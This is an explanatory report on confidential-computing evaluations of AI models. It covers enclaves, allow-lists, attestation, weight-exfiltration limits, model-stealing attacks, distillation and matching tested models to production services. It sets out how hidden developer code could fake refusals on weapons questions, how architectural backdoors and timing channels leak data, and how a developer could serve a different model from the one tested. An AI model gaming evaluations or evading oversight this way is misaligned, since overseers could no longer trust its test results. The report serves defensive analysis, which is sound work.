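The allow-list relies on the fact that much of a developer's inference code, even if it is secret, consists of calls to public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which add, multiply and rearrange large arrays of numbers. Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the code down far enough leaves pieces that contain no trade secrets, because the secret is in how the developer has arranged them. If none of the pieces can send data out of the enclave, no arrangement of them can either, so the evaluator doesn't need to see the arrangement.

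Suppose that the two parties submit this simplified program, in which each has redacted one step.

```python
def answer(question, weights):
    x = embed(question, weights)
    x = REDACTED_BY_DEVELOPER(x, weights)
    return decode(x)

def score(answers):
    marks = REDACTED_BY_EVALUATOR(answers)
    return round(clip(mean(marks), 0, 1), 2)
```

The function `embed` turns the question into numbers, and `decode` turns numbers back into text. The developer's redacted step is the model's architecture, and the evaluator's is its scoring method. The enclave reports only that both have passed the check, since a list of the functions called could reveal something about the architecture. Developers can be very sensitive about such details, and McCann-Sayles and Verma note that even the size of the weights or of the serving code may be secret.

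The evaluator's reviewer can see that the developer's hidden step receives numbers and returns numbers, and that the next line turns the returned numbers into an answer. Visible code then passes the answers to `score`, which the evaluator wrote. If the allow-list is sound, the questions can influence only the answers. The reviewer should also check that the developer doesn't receive the answers, because the hidden step could have copied the questions into them.

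The developer's reviewer sees that `score` receives the answers but not the weights. The last line restricts the average mark to between 0 and 1 and rounds it to two decimal places, so the result can take only 101 values. One run can therefore carry less than 7 bits (log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7), even if the hidden scoring method was written to smuggle out a message. This limit no longer applies if the evaluator also takes away the full answers, and the parties then have to work out how much those could reveal about the weights.

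Both conclusions depend as much on the visible lines as on the allow-list. If the program had passed `weights` to the evaluator's hidden step, syft-restrict could still have approved every function in that step, and the developer's reviewer would have had to notice the extra argument in the visible lines.

### What the checker has to rule out

An allow-list is safe only if its functions have no side effects that matter. A side effect is anything a function does besides returning a value, such as writing a file. PyTorch is mostly arithmetic, but it also has functions that save arrays to disk or send them to another machine, and the list has to leave these out. Trask and colleagues exclude functions that write data to a place from which it could leave. Some functions that never touch a file or a network still need care, because they overwrite an array in memory. The developer's hidden step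 could use one to change the evaluator's earlier answers if it could reach the array that holds them.

The hidden code must also have no way to call a function that isn't on the list. This is hard to enforce in Python, because a program can build a function's name while it is running and then look the function up, or attach a permitted name to a different function. Searching the source for forbidden names would miss both tricks, so the checker has to reject code that uses these features. If the developer can read the error log, the hidden step could also leak a test question by crashing with an error message that contains it.

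*Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) addresses similar problems for ordinary compiled programs. Its system, CAT, starts an enclave that contains a small checker whose source is public. Both parties verify the checker through attestation. The owner of the secret program must compile it with a special tool that inserts a test before every instruction that writes to memory. The test stops the program if the write would land outside the enclave. The owner then sends the machine code to the enclave, and the other party never sees it. The checker reads the machine code to confirm that all the tests are present and that the program cannot jump past a test or rewrite its own instructions while running.

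Both sides need to trust only the checker, which has about 2,000 lines of source code, the libraries it uses, and the enclave itself. They don't have to trust the owner's compiler, because the checker rejects a program with a missing test. Liu and colleagues tested CAT on jobs such as credit scoring and comparing DNA sequences, in an older type of Intel enclave with about 96 megabytes of usable memory. The protections slowed programs by about 20% on average. This result supports the approach, but a large language model on a GPU is a very different program, so the slowdown in a model evaluation could be very different too.

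In the proposal by Trask and colleagues, the equivalent trusted parties are the maintainers of the allow-list, the checker and the public libraries. Both sides can inspect that software, which is much better than having to trust each other's secret code. But the developer has to write its secret code in a form the checker accepts, and Google did not manage this for all of Gemini's code in the 2026 pilot.

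### Messages that permitted operations can carry

Even with the network blocked, the developer's hidden code could leak information through how long it takes to run. For example, the redacted step could repeat a slow multiplication whenever a question concerns pathogens, using only calls on the allow-list. Anyone who could see how long the enclave took over each question would then learn which ones were about pathogens, gaining one bit per question. The machine's operator is well placed to see this, so the leak matters most when the developer runs the machine or has close ties to the company that does.

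CAT has some defences against this. It can pad encrypted messages to a fixed length and send them at constant intervals, though constant intervals make every answer as slow as the slowest one allowed. It can also stop a program that the operating system interrupts suspiciously often, since many attacks on that type of enclave rely on interruptions. Liu and colleagues say that these measures address only some of the ways an enclave's behaviour can reveal its contents.

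The hidden code can also put a message in an output that it is allowed to produce. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, demonstrated this on ordinary model servers, which process several users' requests as a batch to make better use of the GPU. They changed the arrangement of operations inside a model so that one user could receive or control another user's output. The change required only a handful of standard operations, so a check that looked only at which operations the model used would probably have passed it.

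In a double-blind evaluation, all the requests normally come from the evaluator, so no other user can receive a stolen question. A question could still leak if the developer can add its own requests, perhaps to confirm that the model is working, or if one enclave serves several evaluators at once. Küchler and colleagues warn that their attack could bypass the protection of enclaves that process several parties' data in one batch.

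They also built a defence that goes further than an allow-list. Their checker follows where each user's data can travel through the model's operations, without running the model on real inputs. Each user gets a number, and each value in the calculation carries a pair: the lowest and highest numbers of the users whose data may have influenced it. When an operation combines two values, the checker combines their pairs by the rule

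(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d)).

A value that depends only on user 2 carries (2, 2), and one that depends only on user 5 carries (5, 5). Their sum carries (2, 5), and the unequal numbers show that data from different users has mixed. A fixed weight carries (+∞, −∞), which leaves any pair it is combined with unchanged. If every output carries only its own user's number, the checker has proved that no user's data affects another's answer.

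Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. It proved 361 of them free of such leaks and found leaks in 269. The leaks seem accidental. They came from an operation that rounds numbers to save memory, using a scale set by the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. The checker reached no verdict on the other 1,050 files, partly because it requires array sizes to be fixed in advance and a rule for every operation. A proof also holds only for the input sizes tested and doesn't cover timing.

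A checker like this could run inside the enclave on the developer's hidden code and report only its verdict to the evaluator. It would be a valuable addition to an allow-list because it could show that the questions affect only the answers. It couldn't rule out hidden messages in the answers, because an answer is supposed to depend on its question.

### Code that cannot leak can still be dishonest

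Suppose that the checks work perfectly and the developer's redacted step cannot leak anything. It could still give the evaluator false answers. Let x be the numbers that the real model produces and r a set of numbers that `decode` turns into a polite refusal. The hidden step also calculates m, which is 1 if the question looks like a request for help with a weapon and 0 otherwise. It then returns

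y = m·r + (1 − m)·x.

On an ordinary question, m is 0 and the evaluator gets the model's real answer. On a weapons question, m is 1 and the evaluator gets a refusal, whatever the model would have said. The step uses only multiplication, addition and subtraction, so any allow-list that lets a language model run would also allow this step. It sends nothing out and keeps every question secret. As a result, the evaluator would publish a safety score for a model it had not really tested.

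Trask and colleagues conclude that the allow-list lets both parties be "confident of the overall privacy and veracity of the evaluation". By veracity they mean that the machine really runs the program it claims to run. Their argument supports the privacy claim, since it concerns where data can go, but it gives the evaluator no reason to think that the hidden code runs the model faithfully. Attestation can establish that the enclave ran the code both sides approved, but the evaluator approved a step it could not read. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in CAT, which "does not guarantee the correctness of the computation".

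Küchler and colleagues provide some evidence that a developer could build such a trick into a real model. They altered one or two layers so that a trigger in the input would make the model refuse. With the best choice of layers, each of three small models produced an apology on every test input, while the unaltered models did so on 0% to 29% of inputs. A developer in a double-blind evaluation would face a harder task, because it doesn't write the questions and so can't insert a trigger. It would have to recognise the questions by their subject or style, which Küchler and colleagues did not test. But developers already train classifiers to recognise dangerous requests, so this doesn't seem like much of an obstacle.

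Bucknall and colleagues say the evaluator also needs assurance that what it receives is accurate. An allow-list does not provide this. After its own project, EleutherAI similarly concluded that PySyft still needed to provide proof that a remote evaluation had run as specified, on the promised data. The evaluator could get closer to that assurance by insisting that the developer redact less, or by having someone it trusts read the hidden step in full.

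The evaluator could also be dishonest. Its redacted scoring method could mark harmless answers as dangerous, and the developer would see only a score such as 0.62. The developer could dispute the marks if it saw them next to the answers, but the answers would reveal much of what the evaluator had asked.

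## How much the test results can reveal about the weights

An evaluator can learn almost nothing about the weights from a score rounded to two decimal places, but can't learn much about the model's behaviour either. Most evaluators want to read the answers, and some want the numbers inside the model that produced them. Encrypted memory does not protect what the enclave releases on purpose. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that keeping a model confidential also requires defences against attempts to work out its weights and architecture from the deployed model.

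The results could expose a model in three ways. A program in the enclave could copy the weights into the output. The evaluator could calculate part of the model from its answers, or train another model to imitate those answers without learning any of the original weights.

### Copying the weights into the output

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a fixed vocabulary. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, stored at 2 bytes each. The weights fill

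100 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 200 GB.

An evaluator sends this model 12,000 prompts and gets back answers of 500 tokens each, or 6 million tokens in total. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can convey at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, so the answers can carry no more than

6 × 10⁶ × 17 bits ≈ 13 MB,

which is some 15,000 times less than the weights. The gap is wider for the largest models, which had up to a few trillion parameters in 2025 according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.

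The 13 MB figure is an upper limit on the data that could leak through the answers. A program could reach it only by choosing every token to carry data, which would make the answers gibberish. If the program isn't hiding data, the answers contain no copy of the weights. The developer's own code normally picks the tokens, and the developer has no reason to steal its own model. The danger comes from an intruder who takes over that code, or from hidden evaluator code that can reach both the weights and the output, which the allow-list and the visible lines around it should prevent.

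The ceiling rises sharply if the evaluator takes away more than text. Before it picks a token, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these token scores into probabilities. If the enclave released all of them at 2 bytes each, the same test would produce

6 × 10⁶ × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 1.2 TB,

six times the size of the weights. Size alone would no longer rule out a complete copy.

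Developers already use the size of the weights as a defence. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a theft would take long enough for someone to notice. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who takes over a server and hides pieces of the weights in its ordinary answers to customers. It estimates that checking the answers against what the model should have written would stretch the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

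A test in an enclave exposes the weights much less than a commercial service does, because it produces a small amount of text, and only once. The enclave's public program could also count the bytes it releases and stop at an agreed total, and both sides can read that rule in advance. Checking the answers is harder to arrange because it means running the same prompts again on a trusted machine. The developer can't see the prompts, so the second run would also have to take place in an enclave.

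Limiting the size of the output does not protect small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that an owner can monitor and limit a model's output but cannot block it entirely, and that a leak too slow to carry the weights could still carry something small. The most valuable small secret in an enclave is probably the key that decrypts the weights. A typical key has 256 bits, so the rounded marks from 39 runs could hold all of it. Anybody who had already copied the encrypted weights from storage could then decrypt them. The program that loads the weights should therefore delete the key before any of the evaluator's code starts.

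### Calculating part of the model from its answers

An evaluator can learn something about a model from its token scores without planting code. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the final layer of some of the company's commercial models. This layer is the last table of weights a model uses before it picks a token.

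The attack relies on a bottleneck. Just before the final layer, the model has boiled everything down to a list of h numbers, where h is called the model's width. The final layer is a table W with one row for each token in the vocabulary and h columns. Multiplying W by the list g gives the token scores:

z = W·g.

A real model has tens of thousands of token scores but only a few thousand numbers in g, so the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, g might be (a, b) and the scores a, b and a + b. An outsider who saw the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 1, 5) and (2, 2, 4) could work out that the third score is always the sum of the first two, and therefore that all three are computed from only two numbers.

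Carlini and colleagues did the same for large models. They collected token scores for many random prompts, put each prompt's scores in a column of a matrix, and calculated the matrix's rank, which is the number of columns that are not combinations of the others. As prompts are added, the rank stops rising at h. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, it levelled off at almost exactly that number. The same matrix also gives the final layer, but only in the form W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy model, the outsider couldn't tell whether the two hidden numbers were a and b or, for example, a + b and a − b.

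OpenAI's interface gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By raising a few at a time, the researchers could reconstruct the full list of scores. They extracted the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. They did not extract that model's final layer, but estimated that doing so would have cost between $2,000 and $8,000, depending on the version.

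OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reported that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider that still gave any access to token probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) says that the major models no longer accept the queries used in the 2024 attack, but that a slower search might still recover the scores.

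An enclave that released full token scores would remove this protection. If the 100-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192, the evaluator would need slightly more than 8,192 lists of token scores to estimate the final layer. The first 17 answers would provide enough lists, as long as the scores varied enough from list to list. The final layer would contain about 820 million parameters, or 0.8% of the model.

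Recovering much more than the final layer looks very difficult. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to do it, because the earlier layers are separated by nonlinear operations that this kind of algebra can't undo. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final layer, though its width is often a clue to the size of the whole model.

Finlayson and colleagues examined how hard it would be to work out most of the unknown table G. The model rescales its hidden numbers just before the final layer, which places the token scores on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. Anyone who found the ellipse would know much more about the layer. For a model with a width of 8,192, finding it would take about 33.6 million lists of token scores, more than five times what the example test releases. At September 2025 prices, the queries would have cost more than $16 million through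 an interface, and by a rough extrapolation the calculation would then have taken thousands of years.

A developer could add noise to the token scores, but Boyle and colleagues show that if the noise is random each time, an attacker can average it away by repeating a prompt. In their tests, about 40 repeats were enough to weaken the protection. They propose noise that depends on the prompt and a secret key, so that repeating a prompt gives the same noise. They report that this defeats the attacks they tried with little loss in quality. In a double-blind evaluation, however, the evaluator would be measuring a slightly altered model, and only the developer would know the key.

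Releasing fewer numbers is usually simpler. For a multiple-choice test with four options, the evaluator needs four token scores per question, or 96 kilobytes for 12,000 questions. The attack can't find the model's width from four tokens, because it needs scores for more tokens than the width. The enclave's program would have to fix the four tokens in advance. Otherwise, the evaluator could repeat each prompt with different tokens and assemble the full list of scores.

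### Training an imitation on the answers

Imitating a model requires only its ordinary text output. The imitator collects a strong model's answers and trains a cheaper model to produce similar ones, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely use it on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used distillation to copy Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic, the companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic's allegation.

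The alleged total is more than a thousand times the size of a 12,000-prompt test, but the three campaigns differed greatly in size. A secondary account, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, attributes only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 12 or 13 times the size of the test. The answers an evaluator collects would also tend to cover a few narrow subjects, so they would be poor material for copying a model's general abilities.

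Even answers on a narrow subject could be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues note that evaluators often need a version of the model without safeguards to find out the most it can do. If the test concerns pathogens, 12,000 answers from that version might be dangerous even if no one trained a model on them.

An enclave doesn't stop an evaluator from using a model's answers to imitate it, and it hides the questions that the developer would normally check for signs of an attack. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query in an extraction attack can look plausible, so a provider has to look for suspicious patterns across many queries. The developer can still limit how many answers leave the enclave, and the evaluator, unlike the operator of a fraudulent account, is a known organisation that has signed a contract.

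Text answers can also expose details not in the weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on commercial models, reports that simple questions reliably extract system prompts, the hidden instructions a company gives its model before the user's text. It also describes a tool that can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges. A developer that wants to hide its system prompt or model version should assume that the full answers will reveal it.

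### What the evaluator loses with less access

A developer could avoid nearly all these leaks by releasing only scores. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against giving auditors so little. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, while white-box access also lets the auditor study and change the model's internals. An auditor with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so it can find failures but can't prove there are none, and it is likely to miss those that only a rare input triggers.

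An auditor with access to a model's internals can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the model's answer, then use this to find inputs that break its safeguards. The auditor can also fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples was enough to undo a model's safety training. An auditor that can't fine-tune the model might therefore report that the model lacks a dangerous skill that fine-tuning could bring out.

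Bucknall and colleagues explain that an evaluator who sees only text must ask the same question many times to estimate how often the model gets it right, while one who has the token probabilities can read this directly. Evaluators also need the probabilities to calculate some standard measures, such as the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum. It argues that outputs provide concrete evidence of how a system will behave in practice, and that black-box tests work on any type of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It does not specify when an audit needs more. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, since a minimum can fall short of what a rigorous audit requires. A model's answers are probably enough for a benchmark that compares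 models on ordinary tasks, but an evaluator needs more evidence to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous.

The table applies these arguments to the example test, again assuming a width of 8,192.

| What the evaluator receives | Most data that could leave | What the developer risks | What the evaluator still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rounded mark | Under 7 bits | Almost nothing about the weights | Check the marking, or notice behaviour it did not think to count |
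| Full answers | 13 MB | Imitation, and exposure of hidden instructions | Measure the model's confidence without many repeats |
| All token scores | 1.2 TB | The model's width and final layer | Study how the model reached its answer |
| Activations from one layer | 98 GB | Parts of the weights, depending on which numbers leave | Find out whether more training would bring back a dormant skill |
| Answers after fine-tuning | 13 MB for each trained version | Dangerous answers, and a second full copy if the trained weights leave | Judge the data and methods behind the original model |

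Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers, and they can be more revealing than token scores even though they take up less space. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might be able to reconstruct weights from some of them. Suppose that the evaluator receives the numbers that enter one of the model's multiplications and the numbers that come out. If it places 8,192 sufficiently varied inputs side by side in a matrix X and the matching outputs in a matrix Y, then

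Y = W·X, and so W = Y·X⁻¹.

Apart from rounding errors, the evaluator now has that table of weights, again from about 17 answers. It can repeat the calculation for every multiplication whose inputs and outputs it receives. The nonlinear operations that stopped Carlini and colleagues no longer protect the model, because the evaluator can see the numbers on both sides of them. It can't calculate the weights this way if it receives activations from only one point in the model.

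Activations could also expose the evaluator's secrets if the developer received them, perhaps to check that the model was working. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reconstructed prompts from a small language model's activations with almost 80% accuracy.

Fine-tuning carries a different risk, because the trained model is as valuable to a thief as the original. It has to stay in the enclave and be deleted when the enclave shuts down. The evaluator can train the model without holding its weights, as OpenAI's customers have done when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 through its interface. But finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks of experiments. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend that developers share their own training code and settings with auditors. In a double-blind evaluation, this would reveal more of what the developer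 wants to hide.

### Studying the internals without taking them away

How much of a model's internals the evaluator's code can access and how much data leaves the enclave are separate choices. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when auditors can run any analysis on a model's internals but cannot copy its parameters. An enclave suits this kind of access because the code can analyze activations in protected memory and release only the final result.

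One example concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once a user has said that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare sample answers, but with access to the model's activations, its internal numbers, it can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from them. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence than any set of sample answers. Although the classifier needs the 98 GB of activations, the auditor needs only its accuracy, which is less than 7 bits when rounded to two decimal places.

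Even a thousand such results would come to less than a kilobyte. In an ordinary test, the evaluator's hidden code can leak only the answers, because it never touches the weights or activations. Here, however, it has to work on them directly, so the developer loses that protection and relies mainly on the limit on output. That limit has to cover all the runs together, since an evaluator could otherwise collect a little more each time.

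A two-digit result is most useful when the evaluator already knows what it wants to measure. Researchers who are exploring a model usually look at raw activations, notice something odd and decide what to try next, and a two-digit result gives them little information for that. Casper and colleagues suggest letting such auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit. That gives the auditors more freedom, but the developer would control the room and its computers, so the auditors' questions would no longer be private. For remote access, they propose letting the developer object to particular requests and having someone else rule on the objections. In a double-blind evaluation, that person would need to understand what a requested output could reveal about the weights, and might have to read the evaluator's hidden code to find out.

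## Whether the model in the enclave is the model that users get

An evaluator using an enclave studies the copy of the model that the developer chose to upload. The attestation report can show which weights the enclave loaded, provided that the loading program hashes them, but it contains no information about any other machine. It therefore can't confirm McCann-Sayles and Verma's claim that, with an enclave, auditors "know they're testing the correct weights", because whether the weights are correct depends on what the developer gives its customers.

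*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that a developer could easily exploit this. The hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, can start a second enclave beside the attested one and load a different model into it. The enclaves are isolated from each other, so neither can detect the other's model. The product may also run on different servers that don't use enclaves. A developer could therefore test one model and sell another without tampering with an attestation report.

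### What counts as the same model

Even identical weights would not settle the matter, because users deal with a whole service and the weights are only one part of it.

| Part of the service | How it can change the answers | What would have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training can add or remove skills and refusals | Every number, and its place in the model |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights to save memory can change which token scores highest | The weights after rounding |
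| System prompt | Hidden instructions can make the model stricter or more compliant | The full text |
| Safety filters | A separate program can block a question or an answer | The filter's code, and its own weights if it is a model |
| Sampling settings | These control how often the model picks a less likely token | Every setting |
| Tools | Web search or a place to run code can supply what the weights lack | The list of tools and their permissions |
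| Later updates | Any of the above can change the day after the test | A new record for each change |

Sampling settings alone can make a large difference. A model turns a token score z into a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T, the temperature, is a number chosen by whoever runs the model. Suppose that the answer to a dangerous question can start in only two ways, with a refusal that scores 2 or with compliance that scores 0. The chance of compliance is then

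1 / (1 + e^(2/T)),

which is 12% at a temperature of 1 and less than 2% at a temperature of 0.5. If the developer tested at 0.5 and sold the model at 1, users would get more than six times as many harmful answers from the same weights.

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of how a system prompt can change a model's behavior. Private Cloud Compute handles iPhone and Mac requests that are too demanding for the device itself. The researchers gave its model identical résumés under different names and asked it to pick a candidate. It consistently replied that it could not, because the qualifications were the same. When they changed the system prompt to force a choice, it always picked whichever candidate came first. An evaluator who had tested only the first prompt would have reported that the model declines to rank equal candidates,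 even though an employer using the second prompt would have been hiring by list order.

Filters can lead an evaluator to overestimate or underestimate what users can get from a model. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar service for phones, Google's Private AI Compute, in which separate servers check the model's answers against Google's policies and for copyrighted text. Testing such a model without its filter would lead to an overestimate, though it would be the right test of what a thief could do with the weights. Adding a filter for the test and removing it from the product would lead to an underestimate.

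### Tying the product to the test

A developer could close the gap with a commitment, a published hash that binds it to a file without revealing the contents. Let W be the weights, S a file that records everything else in the table, and r a long random number. The developer publishes

C_W = H(W) and C_S = H(r ‖ S).

Nobody could guess the weights, but someone might guess a short system prompt and check the guess by hashing it. The random number prevents this check. Separate hashes for the weights and the system prompt also let outsiders see that the weights haven't changed when the prompt has.

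The commitments then have to connect the test to the product in three steps.

1. Before the test, the developer publishes both hashes in a log that nobody can edit unnoticed.
2. The program that loads the model into the test enclave hashes the weights and settings, and stops if either hash differs from the commitment. The enclave signs the results together with both hashes, much as ManaTEE already signs its results with a hash of the model.
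3. Every server that answers customers does the same check in an enclave of its own, and includes the hashes in its attestation report. The customer's software connects only if they match the ones in the evaluator's published findings.

The loader also has to hash the right information. Gloria Z warns that a careless scheme could give two very different models the same hash, for instance if the developer tries to hide the architecture by leaving out how the numbers are arranged. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 can fill a two-by-two table row by row or column by column. The file and its hash are the same either way, but multiplying the table by the list (1, 0) gives (1, 3) in the first case and (1, 2) in the second.

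Hashing too early causes a similar problem. If the loader hashes the weights and then rounds them, the commitment does not cover the model that runs. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) mentions an attack that swaps a model's weights as a program loads them, and a hash of the stored file could miss that too. Gloria Z adds that the measurement must include any feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments that affect the answers. An unmeasured flag could, for example, switch off the safety filter.

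Different people have to check each part of this chain.

| What has to be true | Who checks it | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The developer committed before the test, and everyone sees the same commitments | The evaluator, and anyone who keeps a copy of the log | The developer could show the evaluator one commitment and customers another |
| The test enclave loaded the committed weights and settings | The evaluator, using the attestation report and the loader's source code | The evaluator could test a substitute |
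| The production server loaded them too | Each customer's software, for each connection | Some or all customers could get a different model |
| The findings refer to these commitments | The customer, or a body that publishes approved commitments | The developer could advertise an old result for a new model |

The production server is the hardest to check, because an attestation report covers one enclave and a large service has many. An evaluator could connect to some of them, but a developer that recognised the evaluator could send it to a server running the tested model and send everyone else to a server running a different one. Gloria Z discusses the same danger for a user whom an attacker wants to single out. The remedies are to hide who is connecting or to have every customer's software check the attestation report. The second remedy works only if someone other than the developer has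 written or inspected that software.

In *How to Prevent Cheating in AI Tests*, Millet proposes a version of this chain on behalf of Mithril Security, which builds enclave software. The test enclave would issue a certificate binding the weights to the results, and users would check it in production. The production server would still have to prove which model it has loaded, because a developer could display a genuine certificate for one model while serving another. Mithril planned to build on AICert, its tool for tracing where a model came from. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, AICert was still under development in August 2025 and was not ready for production use.

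Updates are a harder problem. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a commitment cannot distinguish a minor patch from a new model. Millet treats it as a strength that any change to the model would invalidate the certificate, but developers change their services all the time, sometimes to fix security flaws that shouldn't stay open during a month of retesting. A workable compromise might be to run a short version of the test in the enclave for each new commitment and repeat the full test when the scores change. Customers could at least see from the log how many times the service had changed since the evaluator last examined it.

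### Production services that already run in enclaves

Google and Apple already run language models for the public in attested environments. Both companies built these services to keep users' data private, so identifying the model was not the main aim.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on its own AI chips. Ten consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing it for Google. In the resulting report, Anderson and colleagues explain how a phone comes to trust the service. The phone's software contains a public key, and Google's key store holds the matching private key. The key store decrypts a phone's request only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

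The phone therefore relies on Google's verdict and receives no evidence from the chip that serves the model. Anderson and colleagues consider this strong protection against a rogue employee, but they say Google as an organisation could get around it, for example by having Borg Prime issue a fraudulent token to a modified server. That is a serious gap for assurance 4, because the developer is the party under suspicion.

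Outsiders could check very little themselves at launch. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a ledger where Google publishes hashes of the service's programs, but does not mention hashes of the weights. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify whether a component was genuine. They were also unsure whether some programs depended on configuration files that the ledger did not track. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later releases.

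Apple makes more of its software public. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's original promise to publish the software for every production build and to have its devices send data only to servers that attest to running a published build. In June 2026, Apple and Google announced that part of Private Cloud Compute would run on Google Cloud, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeats the promise to publish all binaries, the compiled programs that the servers run. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation to rely on hardware from at least two independent vendors. The software on Google's host machines is open source (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*).

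None of this identifies the weights. In its announcement, Apple promises to publish programs but does not mention weights. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run a release on their own Macs, but with demonstration models. The contents list of Apple's updated security guide, as reproduced by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, includes a chapter on settings and downloaded assets that manage a running server's behaviour. An evaluator would want to know whether the attestation covers all of these settings and assets. Apple's devices also trust whatever software Apple approves, which protects users from Google but not from Apple changing the model.

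Dittmar and colleagues had to judge from a model's answers whether it was the one Apple had described. They found no reproducible builds and no interface for outside programs, so they switched off a research Mac's protections and sent their own questions. When they gave the model five worked examples first, it scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Apple may have benchmarked a slightly different model, or the gap may have come from differences in the test version, prompting or settings. The researchers thought the settings probably mattered most, but they could not confirm the cause from outside.

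Other developers could build production attestation from parts now on sale. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, describe Google Cloud software that lets a customer's program check that a server is running an authorised workload before sending it a prompt. Intel's verification service now also works with Google's Confidential Space, so Google no longer has to verify its own machines. The workload would still have to hash its weights. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post written a month after Google's launch, put the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027 at about 70%. Developers have their own reason to do this, since a thief would then have to break the enclave to steal the weights.

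### Comparing answers from the two versions

Until production servers can attest to their weights, an evaluator can ask the tested model and the public one the same questions and compare the answers. For this it needs a second set of questions that it is willing to reveal to the developer. The comparison covers only those questions, while the published score depends on the secret ones.

Models also choose their words partly at random, so two copies of the same model will often give different answers. The evaluator has to compare how often each kind of answer occurs. Suppose that the tested version refuses a share p of some requests and the public version refuses a share q. Accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference, the evaluator needs about

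n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent answers from each version. If the tested model refuses 90% of the time and the public one 80%, that comes to about 200 answers from each. This is cheap enough to repeat every week.

A developer that wanted to avoid detection could use the weaker version for only one request in ten. The public service would then refuse 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89% of the time, and the evaluator would need about 14,700 answers from each version. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the share of requests affected, so using the weaker version less often makes the substitution much harder to detect.

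Comparing more kinds of behaviour produces more false alarms. An evaluator that compared two identical models on 20 unrelated topics, at the 5% significance level, would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent difference. The evaluator could require stronger evidence for each topic, but it would then need more answers or miss more real changes.

Narrow changes are even harder to find. Millet recalls PoisonGPT, an experiment in which Mithril altered a model to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The altered model otherwise seemed much the same as the original. If a change affects one prompt in 100,000, an evaluator that sends 12,000 random prompts has an 11% chance of encountering it. The tool in *From Models to Services* tells known model versions apart, which is much easier than noticing one altered fact.

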